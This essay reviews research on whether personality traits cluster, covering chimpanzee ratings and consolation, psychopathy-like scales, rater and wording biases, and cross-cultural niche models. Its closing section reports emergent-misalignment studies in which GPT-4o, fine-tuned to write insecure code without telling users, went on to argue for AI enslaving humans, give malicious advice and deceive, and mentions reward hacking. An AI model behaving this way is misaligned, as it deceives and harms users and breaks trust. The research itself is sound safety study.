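For *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, King and Figueredo (1997) collected ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. Weiss, then their student, recalls that King took 41 of the adjectives from Lewis Goldberg's work on the words people use for human traits. At the time, psychologists were coming to agree that human personality has five broad dimensions, the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and distress) and openness to experience.

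King and Figueredo used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items that rise and fall together across individuals into a few dimensions. They found six dimensions in the chimpanzees. Five resembled human personality dimensions, and the sixth was dominance, or success in competing with others. The correlations between adjectives did not differ from zoo to zoo.

Later researchers have not always found the same six traits. In a larger sample from several settings, they found only dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Weiss, Wilson and colleagues later collected ratings on 24 items for 128 wild chimpanzees in Tanzania for *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (2017).

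In *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) analyzed ratings on the 43 adjectives for 174 chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate center in Georgia. They sorted the adjectives into two dimensions, then three, four and five, to see how the broad dimensions split. An adjective's loading, given in parentheses here, measures how strongly it correlates with a dimension. When there were only two dimensions, one had aggressive (0.86), bullying (0.84) and stingy (0.71) at one end and gentle (−0.78) and sympathetic (−0.64) at the other. Dominant (0.72), persistent (0.63) and independent (0.50) fell at the same end as aggressive, so the dimension seems to cover more than cruelty and kindness.

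With four dimensions, the kind traits separated from the rest. Protective (0.80), helpful (0.73) and sympathetic (0.69) now defined a dimension of their own, on which bullying had a loading of only −0.19 and dominant 0.06. To estimate the correlation between two adjectives, we can multiply their loadings on each dimension and add the products. For helpful and bullying this gives

(−0.10 × 0.64) + (0.07 × −0.52) + (0.09 × 0.09) + (0.73 × −0.19) = −0.23

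The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| | Protective | Helpful | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.57 | | 0.56 |
| Dominant | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Stingy | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Bullying | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.49 |
| Aggressive | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.55 |

Chimpanzees known for helping were also known for protecting others and for sympathy, so these kind traits cluster together. They are not all equally opposed to cruelty. Aggressive chimpanzees scored low on sympathy but only slightly low on protectiveness, and stinginess was almost unrelated to protectiveness. These relationships are approximate because they are based on four dimensions, which do not capture all of the correlation between adjectives.

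The ratings are also noisy. Latzman and colleagues report an average agreement between raters of 0.26, ranging from 0.06 to 0.44 across adjectives, while King and Figueredo report 0.75. These figures may not be comparable, since an average over several raters is more reliable than a single rating. If three people rated each chimpanzee and 0.26 is the reliability of one rating, the average of their ratings would have a reliability of about 0.51.

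In 2011, Weiss, Adams and Johnson looked for a general factor running through all the traits of chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques, and found no evidence of one. We would expect such a factor if chimpanzees varied mainly in how "good" they were.

Some personality dimensions combine friendly and assertive behavior. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* describes a 40-item questionnaire whose designers compared the ratings with separately recorded behavior. Chimpanzees that scored high on extraversion played more, but they also begged more and were more often physically aggressive. High scorers on dominance were more aggressive and displayed more. Agreeableness comes closest to kindness, since high scorers had more friendly contact with others and displaced them less often.

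### Chimpanzees that console

Researchers can also count kind acts directly. When one chimpanzee attacks another, a bystander sometimes goes to the victim and embraces, kisses or grooms it. Primatologists call this consolation, and many regard it as a sign of empathy.

In *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities*, Webb, Romero and colleagues (2017) analyzed 3,003 conflicts among 44 chimpanzees in two groups at Yerkes. One technician watched the groups for 90 minutes about once a week, one group from 1992 to 2000 and the other from 1994 to 2000. The researchers counted a bystander's first friendly contact with the victim within ten minutes of the fight as consolation. They divided each animal's consolations by the number of fights in which it could have consoled someone.

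Twenty-two chimpanzees moved from one age class to another during the study. Their rates of consolation when younger and when older were correlated at 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.82), which is high for animal personality research, especially over several years and a change of life stage. Consolation became rarer with age, but the chimpanzees that consoled most when young still tended to console more than others later.

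The odds that a bystander consoled a given victim in a given period were about 3.4 times as high for relatives and 2.2 times as high for close associates. Individual chimpanzees still differed in how readily they consoled others after the researchers accounted for these relationships, rank, age and sex. The differences also remained after the researchers adjusted for how often each animal made friendly contact in ordinary circumstances.

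Consolation was part of a small cluster. Chimpanzees that consoled more also scored higher on an index of social integration, based on grooming and time spent near others for the older animals and on play for the younger ones. The correlation was 0.43, and with 44 animals the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.64. It is unclear whether having many companions gives chimpanzees more reason to console or consoling gains them companions.

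The odds of consoling a victim were about 70 percent lower for low-ranking bystanders than for middle-ranking ones. Approaching the victim may be dangerous because the fight can start again, and low-ranking animals have more to fear. Some of what looks like a lack of sympathy may be caution. Consoling may also benefit the bystander, for example by protecting it from an attacker looking for a new target. Webb and colleagues consider such explanations less likely than empathy but do not dismiss them.

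Webb (2014) found lasting individual differences in how readily chimpanzees make up after their own fights. Tkaczynski, Mielke and colleagues, in *Long-term repeatability in social behaviour suggests stable social phenotypes in wild chimpanzees*, report stable differences in social behaviour in the wild. *The Tender Side of Apes*, which summarizes a comparison of chimpanzees and bonobos, reports that young animals consoled others most in both species. The comparison also contradicted the popular idea that bonobos are simply the kinder ape.

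Webb and colleagues did not report whether the animals that consoled others most also bullied less or shared more food, which a syndrome of good character would require. Their records of who attacked whom could help answer this. With 44 animals, however, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it were fairly strong, about 0.41 or more. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85 animals.

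### Scales for psychopathy-like traits

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a combination of callousness, poor self-control and outward confidence in humans. One influential theory, the triarchic model, divides it into boldness, meanness and disinhibition (a lack of restraint). In 2015 Robert Latzman and colleagues adapted the model to apes in *A chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) model of triarchic psychopathy constructs*, a study of 238 socially housed chimpanzees. They built their scales from items in an existing primate questionnaire, which they chose by consensus. They then gave 301 people both these items and a human questionnaire to check whether the two measured similar things.

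In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding the Origin of Psychopathic Tendencies Through Chimpanzees*, Latzman explains that the research aims to understand basic dispositions related to mental illness. The researchers do not claim that any chimpanzee is a psychopath.

The table describes the three scales. The internal consistencies come from a later paper, *Triarchic Psychopathy Dimensions in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Latzman, Schapiro and Hopkins, 2017). We can use them to calculate the average correlation between items, with the same formula that gives the reliability of an average of several tests.

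| Scale | Chimpanzees with high scores | Items | Internal consistency | Average correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Dominant, daring; not fearful, anxious, timid or dependent | 6 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Disinhibition | Impulsive, irritable, excitable, jealous, socially inept, inventive; not calm | 7 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Meanness | Bullying, stingy, manipulative; not affectionate, rarely console others | 5 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

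The meanness scale is the most direct evidence for a cluster of cruel traits in an animal, because it combines harming, hoarding and a failure to comfort. An average correlation of 0.29 suggests that these traits are only loosely linked. The traits that make up boldness correlate more strongly.

Murray, Goddard and Gordon (2023), in *Facial Expression of TIPI Personality and CHMP-Tri Psychopathy Traits in Chimpanzees*, compared the three scales with a ten-item version of the Big Five in 21 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo. Meanness correlated at −0.82 with agreeableness and −0.45 with conscientiousness. Disinhibition correlated at −0.69 with conscientiousness. Boldness did not correlate significantly with any of the five traits. Its correlation with agreeableness was −0.12, though with so few animals the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

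Murray and colleagues conclude that boldness may not belong in a model of psychopathy, arguing that it mainly reflects dominance. Dominant chimpanzees did score higher on it. The correlation of −0.82 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the same person filled in both questionnaires and the questions overlap. Someone who has marked a chimpanzee as "sympathetic, warm" is unlikely to say that it doesn't console others.

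Another way to test whether boldness and meanness belong together is to compare relatives, as Latzman's group did among 178 chimpanzees. In mother-raised chimpanzees, genes and environment both contributed to the link between meanness and disinhibition, while the links between boldness and the other two traits came mainly from the environment. All three traits were heritable in this group, but none was detectably heritable in chimpanzees raised by humans in a nursery. This could mean that upbringing changes how much genes matter, but the nursery group was also smaller, which makes heritability harder to detect.

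In the 2017 paper, Latzman and colleagues studied one gene, *AVPR1A*, which codes for a receptor for the hormone vasopressin. In voles, especially males, researchers have linked this gene to pair bonding as well as to aggression and territorial defense, so the same biology may affect both affectionate and hostile behavior. Among mother-reared chimpanzees, variants of the gene were associated with disinhibition and boldness, but not with meanness. The association with boldness ran in opposite directions in males and females. The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which variant goes with more disinhibition, so it is a weak basis for any conclusion about direction. Latzman and colleagues also acknowledge that findings about single genes often fail to replicate.

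### Human words and human raters

Apart from the counts of consolation and the other recorded behavior, most of this evidence comes from people rating chimpanzees with words for human traits. A keeper who believes gentle people are sympathetic may assume a gentle chimpanzee is too, without having seen it comfort anyone. The cluster of traits would then come from the keeper's beliefs, as can happen when people rate one another.

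In 2012, Weiss and colleagues tested whether the personality dimensions found in chimpanzees and orangutans were projections by their human raters. People who knew the apes had rated each one on 40 or 50 items, often with several raters per ape. The researchers statistically removed differences between raters, then checked whether the dimensions remained. The chimpanzees still had dimensions like the five human personality dimensions, while the orangutans had only three. Faunalytics summarized the conclusion in the title *Nonhuman Primates Personalities Are Not Anthropomorphic Projections*.

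The difference between the species is good evidence that raters weren't simply applying their picture of human personality to any ape, because then both species should have had the same structure. A skeptic could reply that people hold different stereotypes of chimpanzees and orangutans.

The harder problem is a belief that all the raters share. Suppose that gentleness and sympathy are uncorrelated in a group of chimpanzees, and that every rater perceives gentleness correctly but judges sympathy partly by it:

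rated sympathy = 0.8 × true sympathy + 0.6 × gentleness

If both traits have a variance of 1, rated sympathy and gentleness will have a correlation of 0.6, although the true correlation is zero. Correcting for differences between raters won't change this, because the raters will agree perfectly. In the earlier table, aggression was more opposed to sympathy than to helping or protecting. We might expect this if raters treated "sympathetic" and "aggressive" as opposites, but it would also appear if aggressive chimpanzees really were less sympathetic.

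The choice of questions can also create a dimension. Toms, Echevarria and Jouandot (2010), in *A Methodological Review of Personality-Related Studies in Fish*, warn that the labels researchers give to factors are partly subjective, and that factor analysis can't extract more than researchers put in. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* applies a similar argument to apes. Raters usually score whether an animal is dominant, submissive, bullying or aggressive on a questionnaire that describes all four in terms of competition, so the wording could produce a dominance factor. Researchers could check this by rating humans on the ape questionnaire. If a dominance factor appears in humans too, the questionnaire may be producing it.

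In a study by Murray and colleagues, a rater scored each of the Chester chimpanzees from a photograph of its face before observing them. The scores for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness correlated at 0.51 to 0.60 with those the same person gave after about 35 hours of observation. Murray and colleagues take this as evidence that a chimpanzee's face conveys its personality, but the rater's first impressions may have influenced the later scores. A second rater who knew the animals agreed closely with the later scores, which makes that explanation less likely, although the faces could have influenced both raters in the same way.

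Recorded behavior is a better check. The chimpanzees rated as bolder in the 2015 study approached a mannequin more often, so those ratings reflected something the animals did. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) found that ratings of specific behavior predicted what great apes did better than ratings on trait adjectives did. In *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, Uher, Asendorpf and Call recorded behavior instead of using ratings. They measured 76 behaviors in 20 apes, in 14 laboratory situations and two group settings. They repeated everything after a two-week break, and the results were substantially stable.

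Individual differences in apes therefore don't depend on the words people use to describe them. The clusters might, because Uher and colleagues studied only five animals of each species, far too few to establish which behaviors go together. For kindness, the strongest evidence from recorded behavior concerns one act, consolation, and its link to social integration. The evidence for a wider cluster of helping, protecting and sympathy still comes mostly from ratings.

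The meanness scale includes an item on whether a chimpanzee often consoles others in distress, a behavior that Webb and colleagues counted directly. If keepers rated a group of chimpanzees while an observer who had not seen the ratings counted consolations, attacks and shared food, researchers could check whether the traits are correlated in the counts as well as in the ratings.

### Boldness, aggression and exploration as substitutes

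Most animal research measures boldness, aggression and exploration. Boldness is a poor substitute for moral traits because it can serve kind or cruel ends. A chimpanzee that isn't afraid can take food from a weaker one or sit beside the victim of a fight. The dominance item on the boldness scale covers both threatening others and decisively stepping into their disputes. In fish, Toms and colleagues report that boldness is linked to both inspecting predators and defending against them.

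Aggression is more informative, but only about some of the traits we would call kind. The aggressive chimpanzees at Yerkes were rated low on gentleness and sympathy but only slightly below average on protectiveness. An animal that attacks readily may be a bully, or it may drive predators away from the young. It may also be a good parent, since extra testosterone reduced parental care in male juncos but not in longspurs. Low aggression does not imply generosity either, since a peaceful animal may never help others. A fox that is tame with its handlers may also be no gentler with other foxes.

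Exploration has little to do with harming others. In the two-dimension analysis at Yerkes, "inquisitive" loaded 0.09 on the dimension of aggression and bullying and 0.71 on the other, which also included sociable, playful and affectionate. We therefore can't infer from a syndrome of boldness, aggression and exploration in a fish whether honesty, generosity and restraint would cluster in the same way.

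## Clusters that depend on human description and society

Keepers who rate chimpanzees may bring human assumptions to the task, and people may do the same when they rate one another. Human trait clusters also have two possible sources that animals mostly lack. People describe one another in words with overlapping meanings, which could make traits seem correlated when they aren't. People in large societies also take up many different jobs and social roles, which could make traits correlated without any shared gene or hormone.

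### Ratings by strangers

In 1966 the psychologists Frank Passini and Warren Norman put university students who were strangers into small groups for less than 15 minutes, without letting them talk. The students then rated one another's personalities. They had seen faces, clothes and posture, but had almost no evidence about whether someone was responsible or cooperative. Factor analysis of their ratings still gave much the same five factors as earlier ratings by people who knew each other well.

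The students presumably filled the gaps with shared assumptions, as chimpanzee keepers may do. A rater who saw someone smile might mark him as good-natured and also as cooperative.

The students could still have been right, since they may have learned from experience that good-natured people tend to cooperate and applied this to people they had just met. But the experiment shows that finding the usual factors in a set of ratings is poor evidence that the people rated have those clusters.

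People's descriptions of someone they know only at a distance can also have fewer factors. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* cites research in which descriptions of politicians, whom people knew mainly through the media, had only two or three factors. A language model learns about almost everyone through text, so it may learn a similarly simplified picture of some people.

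Ratings by acquaintances contain real information about individuals. *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers* (1987) analyzed 738 peer ratings of 275 adults. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.65, and the average peer rating correlated with self-reports at 0.25 to 0.62. However, two friends' agreement that Ann is sociable and Bill is not doesn't show whether sociable people also tend to be kind.

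### The argument over word meanings

In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that ratings from memory mostly reflect which words have similar meanings. They called this the systematic distortion hypothesis. To test it, they compared three sets of correlations between categories of behavior. The first came from acts that observers recorded as they happened, the second from ratings that the observers made later from memory, and the third from judgments of how similar the categories were in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, give the average results from seven studies:

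| Patterns compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and similarity of meaning | 0.75 |
| Recorded acts and similarity of meaning | 0.26 |
| Recorded acts and ratings from memory | 0.25 |

On this view, an observer who remembers that a boy boasted but has forgotten how much he talked at dinner will rate him as talkative, because boasting and talking seem alike. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that individuals differ in lasting ways but doubted that these differences cluster in the way trait words suggest.

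Some of the data came from a 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp. Romer and Revelle reprint figures for five of the behaviors it covered, all related to extraversion, such as telling stories of one's own exploits and talking a lot at the table. The correlations between these five averaged 0.16 in the observers' records and 0.76 in their later ratings. The 0.16 is close to the corrected average of about 0.2 for raw correlations in vertebrates, although one camp is weak evidence about how loosely human behaviors are linked.

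Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne replied in 1979 that counting acts is not an adequate way to measure complex psychological traits. The correlations depend on how researchers define the categories, so counts and ratings may match poorly because the counts are flawed. For example, researchers may count a mumbled "well done" and a heartfelt speech as one act of praise each. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but said the objection was irrelevant, because they were testing people's memories rather than designing a personality test. They needed a simple record to check those memories against.

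Romer and Revelle identified a more specific problem with the counts, which arises because observers usually record only the category that best fits an act. If someone takes charge of a meeting, the observer ticks only "dominant", although taking charge is also somewhat extraverted. The table shows how this affects the correlations. It assumes eight people who each show one of eight traits. The traits are arranged in a circle, with those similar in meaning next to each other and opposites across from each other.

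| Pair of traits | Observer ticks one category per act | Observer scores each act on every category |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant and extraverted (neighbors) | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Dominant and warm (a quarter-circle apart) | −0.14 | 0 |
| Dominant and submissive (opposites) | −0.14 | −1 |

When observers record only one category for each behavior, related traits look no more alike than opposite ones. Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 short descriptions of eight imaginary men, for instance that Rick was self-confident at a meeting. Four students picked one category for each description, and the other four scored each description on all eight categories. Everyone then rated the men from memory. The correlations between traits in the immediate records were compared with those in the ratings from memory, and the two sets correlated at 0.45 for the students who picked one category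 and at 0.91 for those who scored all eight.

So the poor match that Shweder and D'Andrade found could come from the recording method. But the experiment can't show that real people's traits go together, because the men were imaginary and the descriptions already contained trait words. Scoring every act on every category also guarantees some correlation, since one act raises two scores. The mosquitofish experiment had a similar flaw, because the researchers scored two tests by the same measure, distance swum. A behavioral syndrome links two behaviors that could occur separately, while "dominant" and "extraverted" may describe the same act.

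Part of a human trait cluster may therefore be an overlap between definitions, which is neither a mistake nor a discovery about people. Psychologists often treat this overlap as useful. Romer and Revelle argue that if people answer similar questions similarly, the questionnaire is working as it should. Henry, Wood and colleagues (2024) use people's judgments of similar meaning as an independent measure of how much personality traits overlap. That is a reasonable way to find out whether two scales measure the same thing, but it doesn't help us learn whether honest people are also generous, because those are different traits.

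The kind of word used in ratings may matter too. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish action verbs from trait adjectives. They propose that action verbs describe what a person did in a situation and that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings that use them. If they are right, we should trust a correlation between "hit" and "stole" more than one between "aggressive" and "dishonest".

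### Predicting answers from wording

Language models have made it possible to measure how well the wording of a questionnaire's items predicts the correlations between people's answers. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analyzing questionnaires without any responses, lists ten papers that found some relationship between the two.

The most careful test is by Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*. They started with a model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Sentences with related meanings get nearby positions. They used the closeness of two questionnaire items to predict how strongly people's answers to them would correlate.

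The original model handled opposites badly. It placed "I am the life of the party" about as close to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32). Hommel and Arslan therefore trained it first to give contradictory sentences negative scores, and then to predict 74,339 correlations from existing surveys. They tested it on 246 other items, which form 30,135 pairs, using answers from the 387 American adults who remained after exclusions.

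After adjustment for sampling error, the trained model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the actual correlations between items, explaining about 35 percent of their variation. For whole scales, the figures were 0.84 and 71 percent. Scales are easier to predict because averaging several items cancels some of the error. The original model reached only 0.33 for items, which explains about 11 percent of the variation. Accuracy varied by subject, from 0.34 for attitudes to 0.75 for questions about work.

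The trained model predicts from the wording alone, but it has learned from many thousands of human answers how traits go together. The lower figure of 0.33 is therefore a better guide to what the model could learn from ordinary text. That figure probably underestimates what text contains, because some of the original model's errors came from how it handled negation.

Larger general-purpose models seem to do well without this special training. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and had the models answer nine other scales as those people might.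 The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed the pattern in the human data. Some of these questionnaires may have been in the models' training text, a concern Hommel and Arslan raise about other models, so the models may do better with familiar items than they would with new ones.

Wording could predict answers for two reasons. "I make friends easily" and "I am sociable" mean nearly the same thing, so anyone who agrees with one should agree with the other. "I often feel blue" and "I feel that my life lacks direction" mean different things, but people who feel one way may often feel the other, and write about both. A language model learns meaning from the contexts in which words appear, so both kinds of connection lead it to represent the sentences as similar. Hommel and Arslan count every such pattern as part of meaning, so their accuracy figures don't separate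 shared definitions from knowledge about people.

The questionnaire answers are also self-descriptions, so a model that predicted them perfectly might have learned only how people describe themselves. A better test would be to have models predict correlations between acts that observers counted, such as those of the boys at the summer camp, using pairs of acts that don't overlap in meaning.

### Personality among the Tsimane

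If trait clusters came only from biology, they should be much the same in every society. Michael Gurven and colleagues tested this with the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. They translated a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, dropped one question that had no suitable equivalent, and gave the other 43 to 632 adults. The answers did not fit the five factors well, so in their 2013 paper the researchers described them with two broad factors, which they called prosociality and industriousness. *Personality traits across countries* compares these to agreeableness and conscientiousness.

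The five factors may fit the Tsimane poorly because of the questionnaire. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites research in which Big Five questionnaires worked less well outside rich, industrialized, educated countries, especially in face-to-face interviews. People with little schooling may find it strange to rate themselves on dozens of abstract statements. Gurven and colleagues tested for this effect, but the five factors fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish, or when 430 adults rated their spouses. Inexperience with questionnaires is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though a questionnaire developed elsewhere may still miss distinctions that matter to the Tsimane.

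There is also good evidence that personality structure is similar across cultures. In *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), college students in 50 cultures rated 11,985 people they knew well. The American five-factor structure appeared clearly in most cultures and was recognizable in all. But college students have similar schooling and probably similar ideas about personality, so the study is not a good test of whether the structure appears among forager-farmers. *Personality traits across countries* also cites a nearly identical genetic structure in Japan, Germany and Canada, which suggests that genes contribute to the five factors in those three large industrial societies.

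### How social roles could link traits

Smaldino and colleagues (2019), in *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure*, proposed that the number of social roles in a society affects how tightly its members' traits are correlated. They call each role a niche, meaning a particular way of making a living or getting on with others. A computer model showed how this could work:

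1. Each person starts with a random value between 0 and 1 for every trait. This is the person's temperament, and the traits are uncorrelated.
2. Each niche has its own randomly chosen ideal value for every trait.
3. Each person joins the niche whose ideals are closest to their temperament, unless it is full.
4. Each trait then moves part of the way toward the niche's ideal. The fraction p, called plasticity, is 0 if people never change and 1 if they come to match the niche exactly.

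Suppose four people live in a fishing village where p is 0.5. At first the only roles are boat captain, with ideal values of 0.9 for daring and 0.7 for talkativeness, and net mender, with 0.1 and 0.3. Then the village adds two roles, shopkeeper (0.3, 0.9) and diver (0.7, 0.1). In the table, each pair of numbers gives daring first and talkativeness second.

| Person | Temperament | After settling into one of two roles | After settling into one of four roles |
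|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.8 | Captain: 0.85, 0.75 | Captain: 0.85, 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.8, 0.2 | Captain: 0.85, 0.45 | Diver: 0.75, 0.15 |
| Carla | 0.2, 0.8 | Net mender: 0.15, 0.55 | Shopkeeper: 0.25, 0.85 |
| David | 0.2, 0.2 | Net mender: 0.15, 0.25 | Net mender: 0.15, 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

If the village has only two roles, Ben has to become more talkative to be a good captain, and Carla has to become quieter. Daring and talkativeness then become correlated across the village, though nothing in anyone's body links them. If there are four roles, Ben can stay both daring and quiet.

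I chose those four roles to make the correlation disappear. With randomly chosen ideals some correlation remains, but it shrinks as the number of niches grows. If everyone matches their niche exactly, the expected squared correlation between two traits is 1 / (M − 1), where M is the number of niches. That is 1 for two niches, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. The number of niches also limits the number of factors. With two niches, everyone is at one of two points, and a single line connects them, so one factor describes everybody. Each additional niche can add another factor.

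The model predicts how tightly traits cluster, but not which traits cluster together. Because the ideals are random, the captain could as easily have been daring and quiet, which would have made the correlation negative. Something else, such as what people in small communities need from one another, has to explain why Tsimane traits grouped into prosociality and industriousness. The model also gives each person a single niche for life, while a real person may be a farmer, a mother and a healer at once.

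Smaldino and colleagues propose that their account also applies to other species, since animals can have niches too. They cite delicate skinks, small lizards whose trait correlations differ greatly between populations. But human societies keep inventing new roles, and people can learn to fill them within a lifetime.

### Evidence from many countries

An earlier study of 55 nations by members of this group found that the Big Five traits were more strongly correlated in less complex societies. Smaldino and colleagues used the same nations to test a new prediction of the model, that people differ more from one another where there are more niches. They measured a nation's complexity by its urbanization, the variety of its products and its level of human development. Personalities varied more in more complex nations (standardized coefficient 0.43), even after the researchers adjusted for some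 biases in how people answer questionnaires.

Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 685,089 people in 115 nations. Again, nations with greater niche diversity had weaker correlations between traits and more dimensions of personality. Niche diversity was not consistently related to how much people varied on each trait, so this new prediction was less well supported than the main one.

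That matters because Smaldino and colleagues had used variation to argue against a rival explanation. Simpler societies might have just as many niches but stricter norms, which would make people conform more closely to their roles. In the computer model, greater conformity also strengthens the correlations. Smaldino and colleagues replied that it would not reduce the number of factors or produce the steady increase in variation they had found. The argument from variation is now weaker, but the argument from the number of factors is unaffected.

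Comparisons between countries can't show that roles cause the difference, since countries with more kinds of work also tend to have more schooling. If less-educated people answered more erratically, their traits should look less correlated. But if they tended to agree with every statement, unrelated traits could look correlated. It would be better to follow people in a small community as it gains new kinds of work.

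If the niche hypothesis is right, a language model's training text should contain looser trait correlations than text about small farming communities would, because most of it probably comes from large societies with many roles. A model could learn one society's pattern and apply it to people in general.

### How a cluster gets into text

The cause of a cluster can differ from the way a language model acquires it. Genes may link two traits in people, and a model without genes can still learn the link if writers describe it. The table gives examples.

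| Cluster | Probable origin | How well ordinary writing records it |
|---|---|---|
| Pale plumage and not fighting in male ruffs | An inverted stretch of chromosome | Well, because people can see both |
| Low cortisol response and quick routines in proactive animals | Inherited differences in physiology | Poorly, outside scientific papers |
| "Dominant" and "extraverted" in ratings | Partly the overlap in meaning | Well, because the words carry it |
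| Traits that people share because of their work | Social roles | Well for societies that people write about often |

Text is best at recording how people interact. Court reports, novels, letters and gossip columns are full of people helping, threatening, deceiving and forgiving one another, and often give the motives and consequences. A biography or long novel may follow one person for decades, which gives readers some evidence of lasting character, much as repeated behavioral tests do for a fish.

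Human writing is a poor record of what happens inside the body. A novelist can describe a man's shaking hands, but most writers don't know the levels of cortisol or other hormones in anyone's blood.

Writers also often leave out temporary states such as hunger. A witness might report that a man shouted at a waiter and then drove home recklessly, without knowing that he had missed two meals. The report makes him look both aggressive and reckless, though he may have been neither the next day. Researchers face the same problem when they test a fish on only one afternoon. If most people appear in the text only once, a model could learn correlations caused by passing moods as if they reflected lasting traits.

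Writers also choose whom to write about. In a hypothetical town of 100 bold people and 100 shy people, ten people in each group are violent, so boldness and violence are unrelated. The newspaper covers all 20 violent people. It also covers 45 peaceful bold people, who rescue swimmers and climb mountains, but only nine peaceful shy people, who seldom do anything newsworthy. Among the people in the newspaper, boldness and violence have a correlation of −0.34. A reader who knew the town only through its newspaper would wrongly conclude that shy people are more likely to be violent than bold people.

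Stories need both brave heroes and brave villains, whether or not courage is related to kindness in real people. Text can therefore preserve a real cluster, weaken it, reverse it or create one that never existed. Scientific papers also describe clusters that ordinary people never notice. A model trained on research about coping styles might correctly answer that proactive animals form routines quickly, but this wouldn't show whether the model's own willingness to take risks was connected with how rigidly it followed a routine.

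## Trait clusters observed in language models

Researchers look for trait clusters in language models by studying the models' behavior. Some have trained a model in one behavior and checked whether its other behaviors changed too, much as van Oers bred great tits for exploration and then tested their risk-taking. Others have compared many existing models, as biologists compare the fish in a pond.

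### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Afterwards, on tasks unrelated to code, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. AI researchers call behavior "misaligned" when it conflicts with what people want from a system. This misalignment is "emergent" because the training examples covered only code.

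Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Nature* with *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. These are the main rates for GPT-4o, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026).

| Behavior | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | Rarely | More than 80% of the time |
| Gives misaligned answers to a particular set of unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% of the time |

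The 20 percent figure depends on which questions the researchers asked, so it isn't a general rate of bad behavior. They also found the effect in other models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as material for teaching security. The second control is more informative because it shows that training on insecure code is not enough to cause the wider change. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant acting badly toward the user.

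Other researchers have since produced the effect with different examples, including bad medical advice and reward hacks, in which a model cheats a test instead of doing the task. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists these replications, along with others in models that reason at length before answering and in "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, lists a paper that found the effect across three model families, many model sizes and several fine-tuning methods.

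*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a survey in which experts failed to predict that training a model on a narrow harmful task could make it broadly misaligned. The paper also found that a model can learn the narrow task without the broader change, but that the broad change is more stable and more efficient. The behaviors are therefore strongly linked but separable, like two traits whose genetic correlation slows their separate evolution without preventing it.

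One objection is that developers don't normally train a model only on insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. An OpenAI experiment on good behavior did mix its special examples with ordinary ones.

### Training for good behavior

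In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), and 12 settings, such as health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote conversations that each combined a trait with a setting. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a software update. Because the change is only cosmetic, a good answer updates at most a few robots, while they are on their chargers and with a way to undo the change.

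These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and the rest was the usual mix. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual mix alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the specially trained model scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406.

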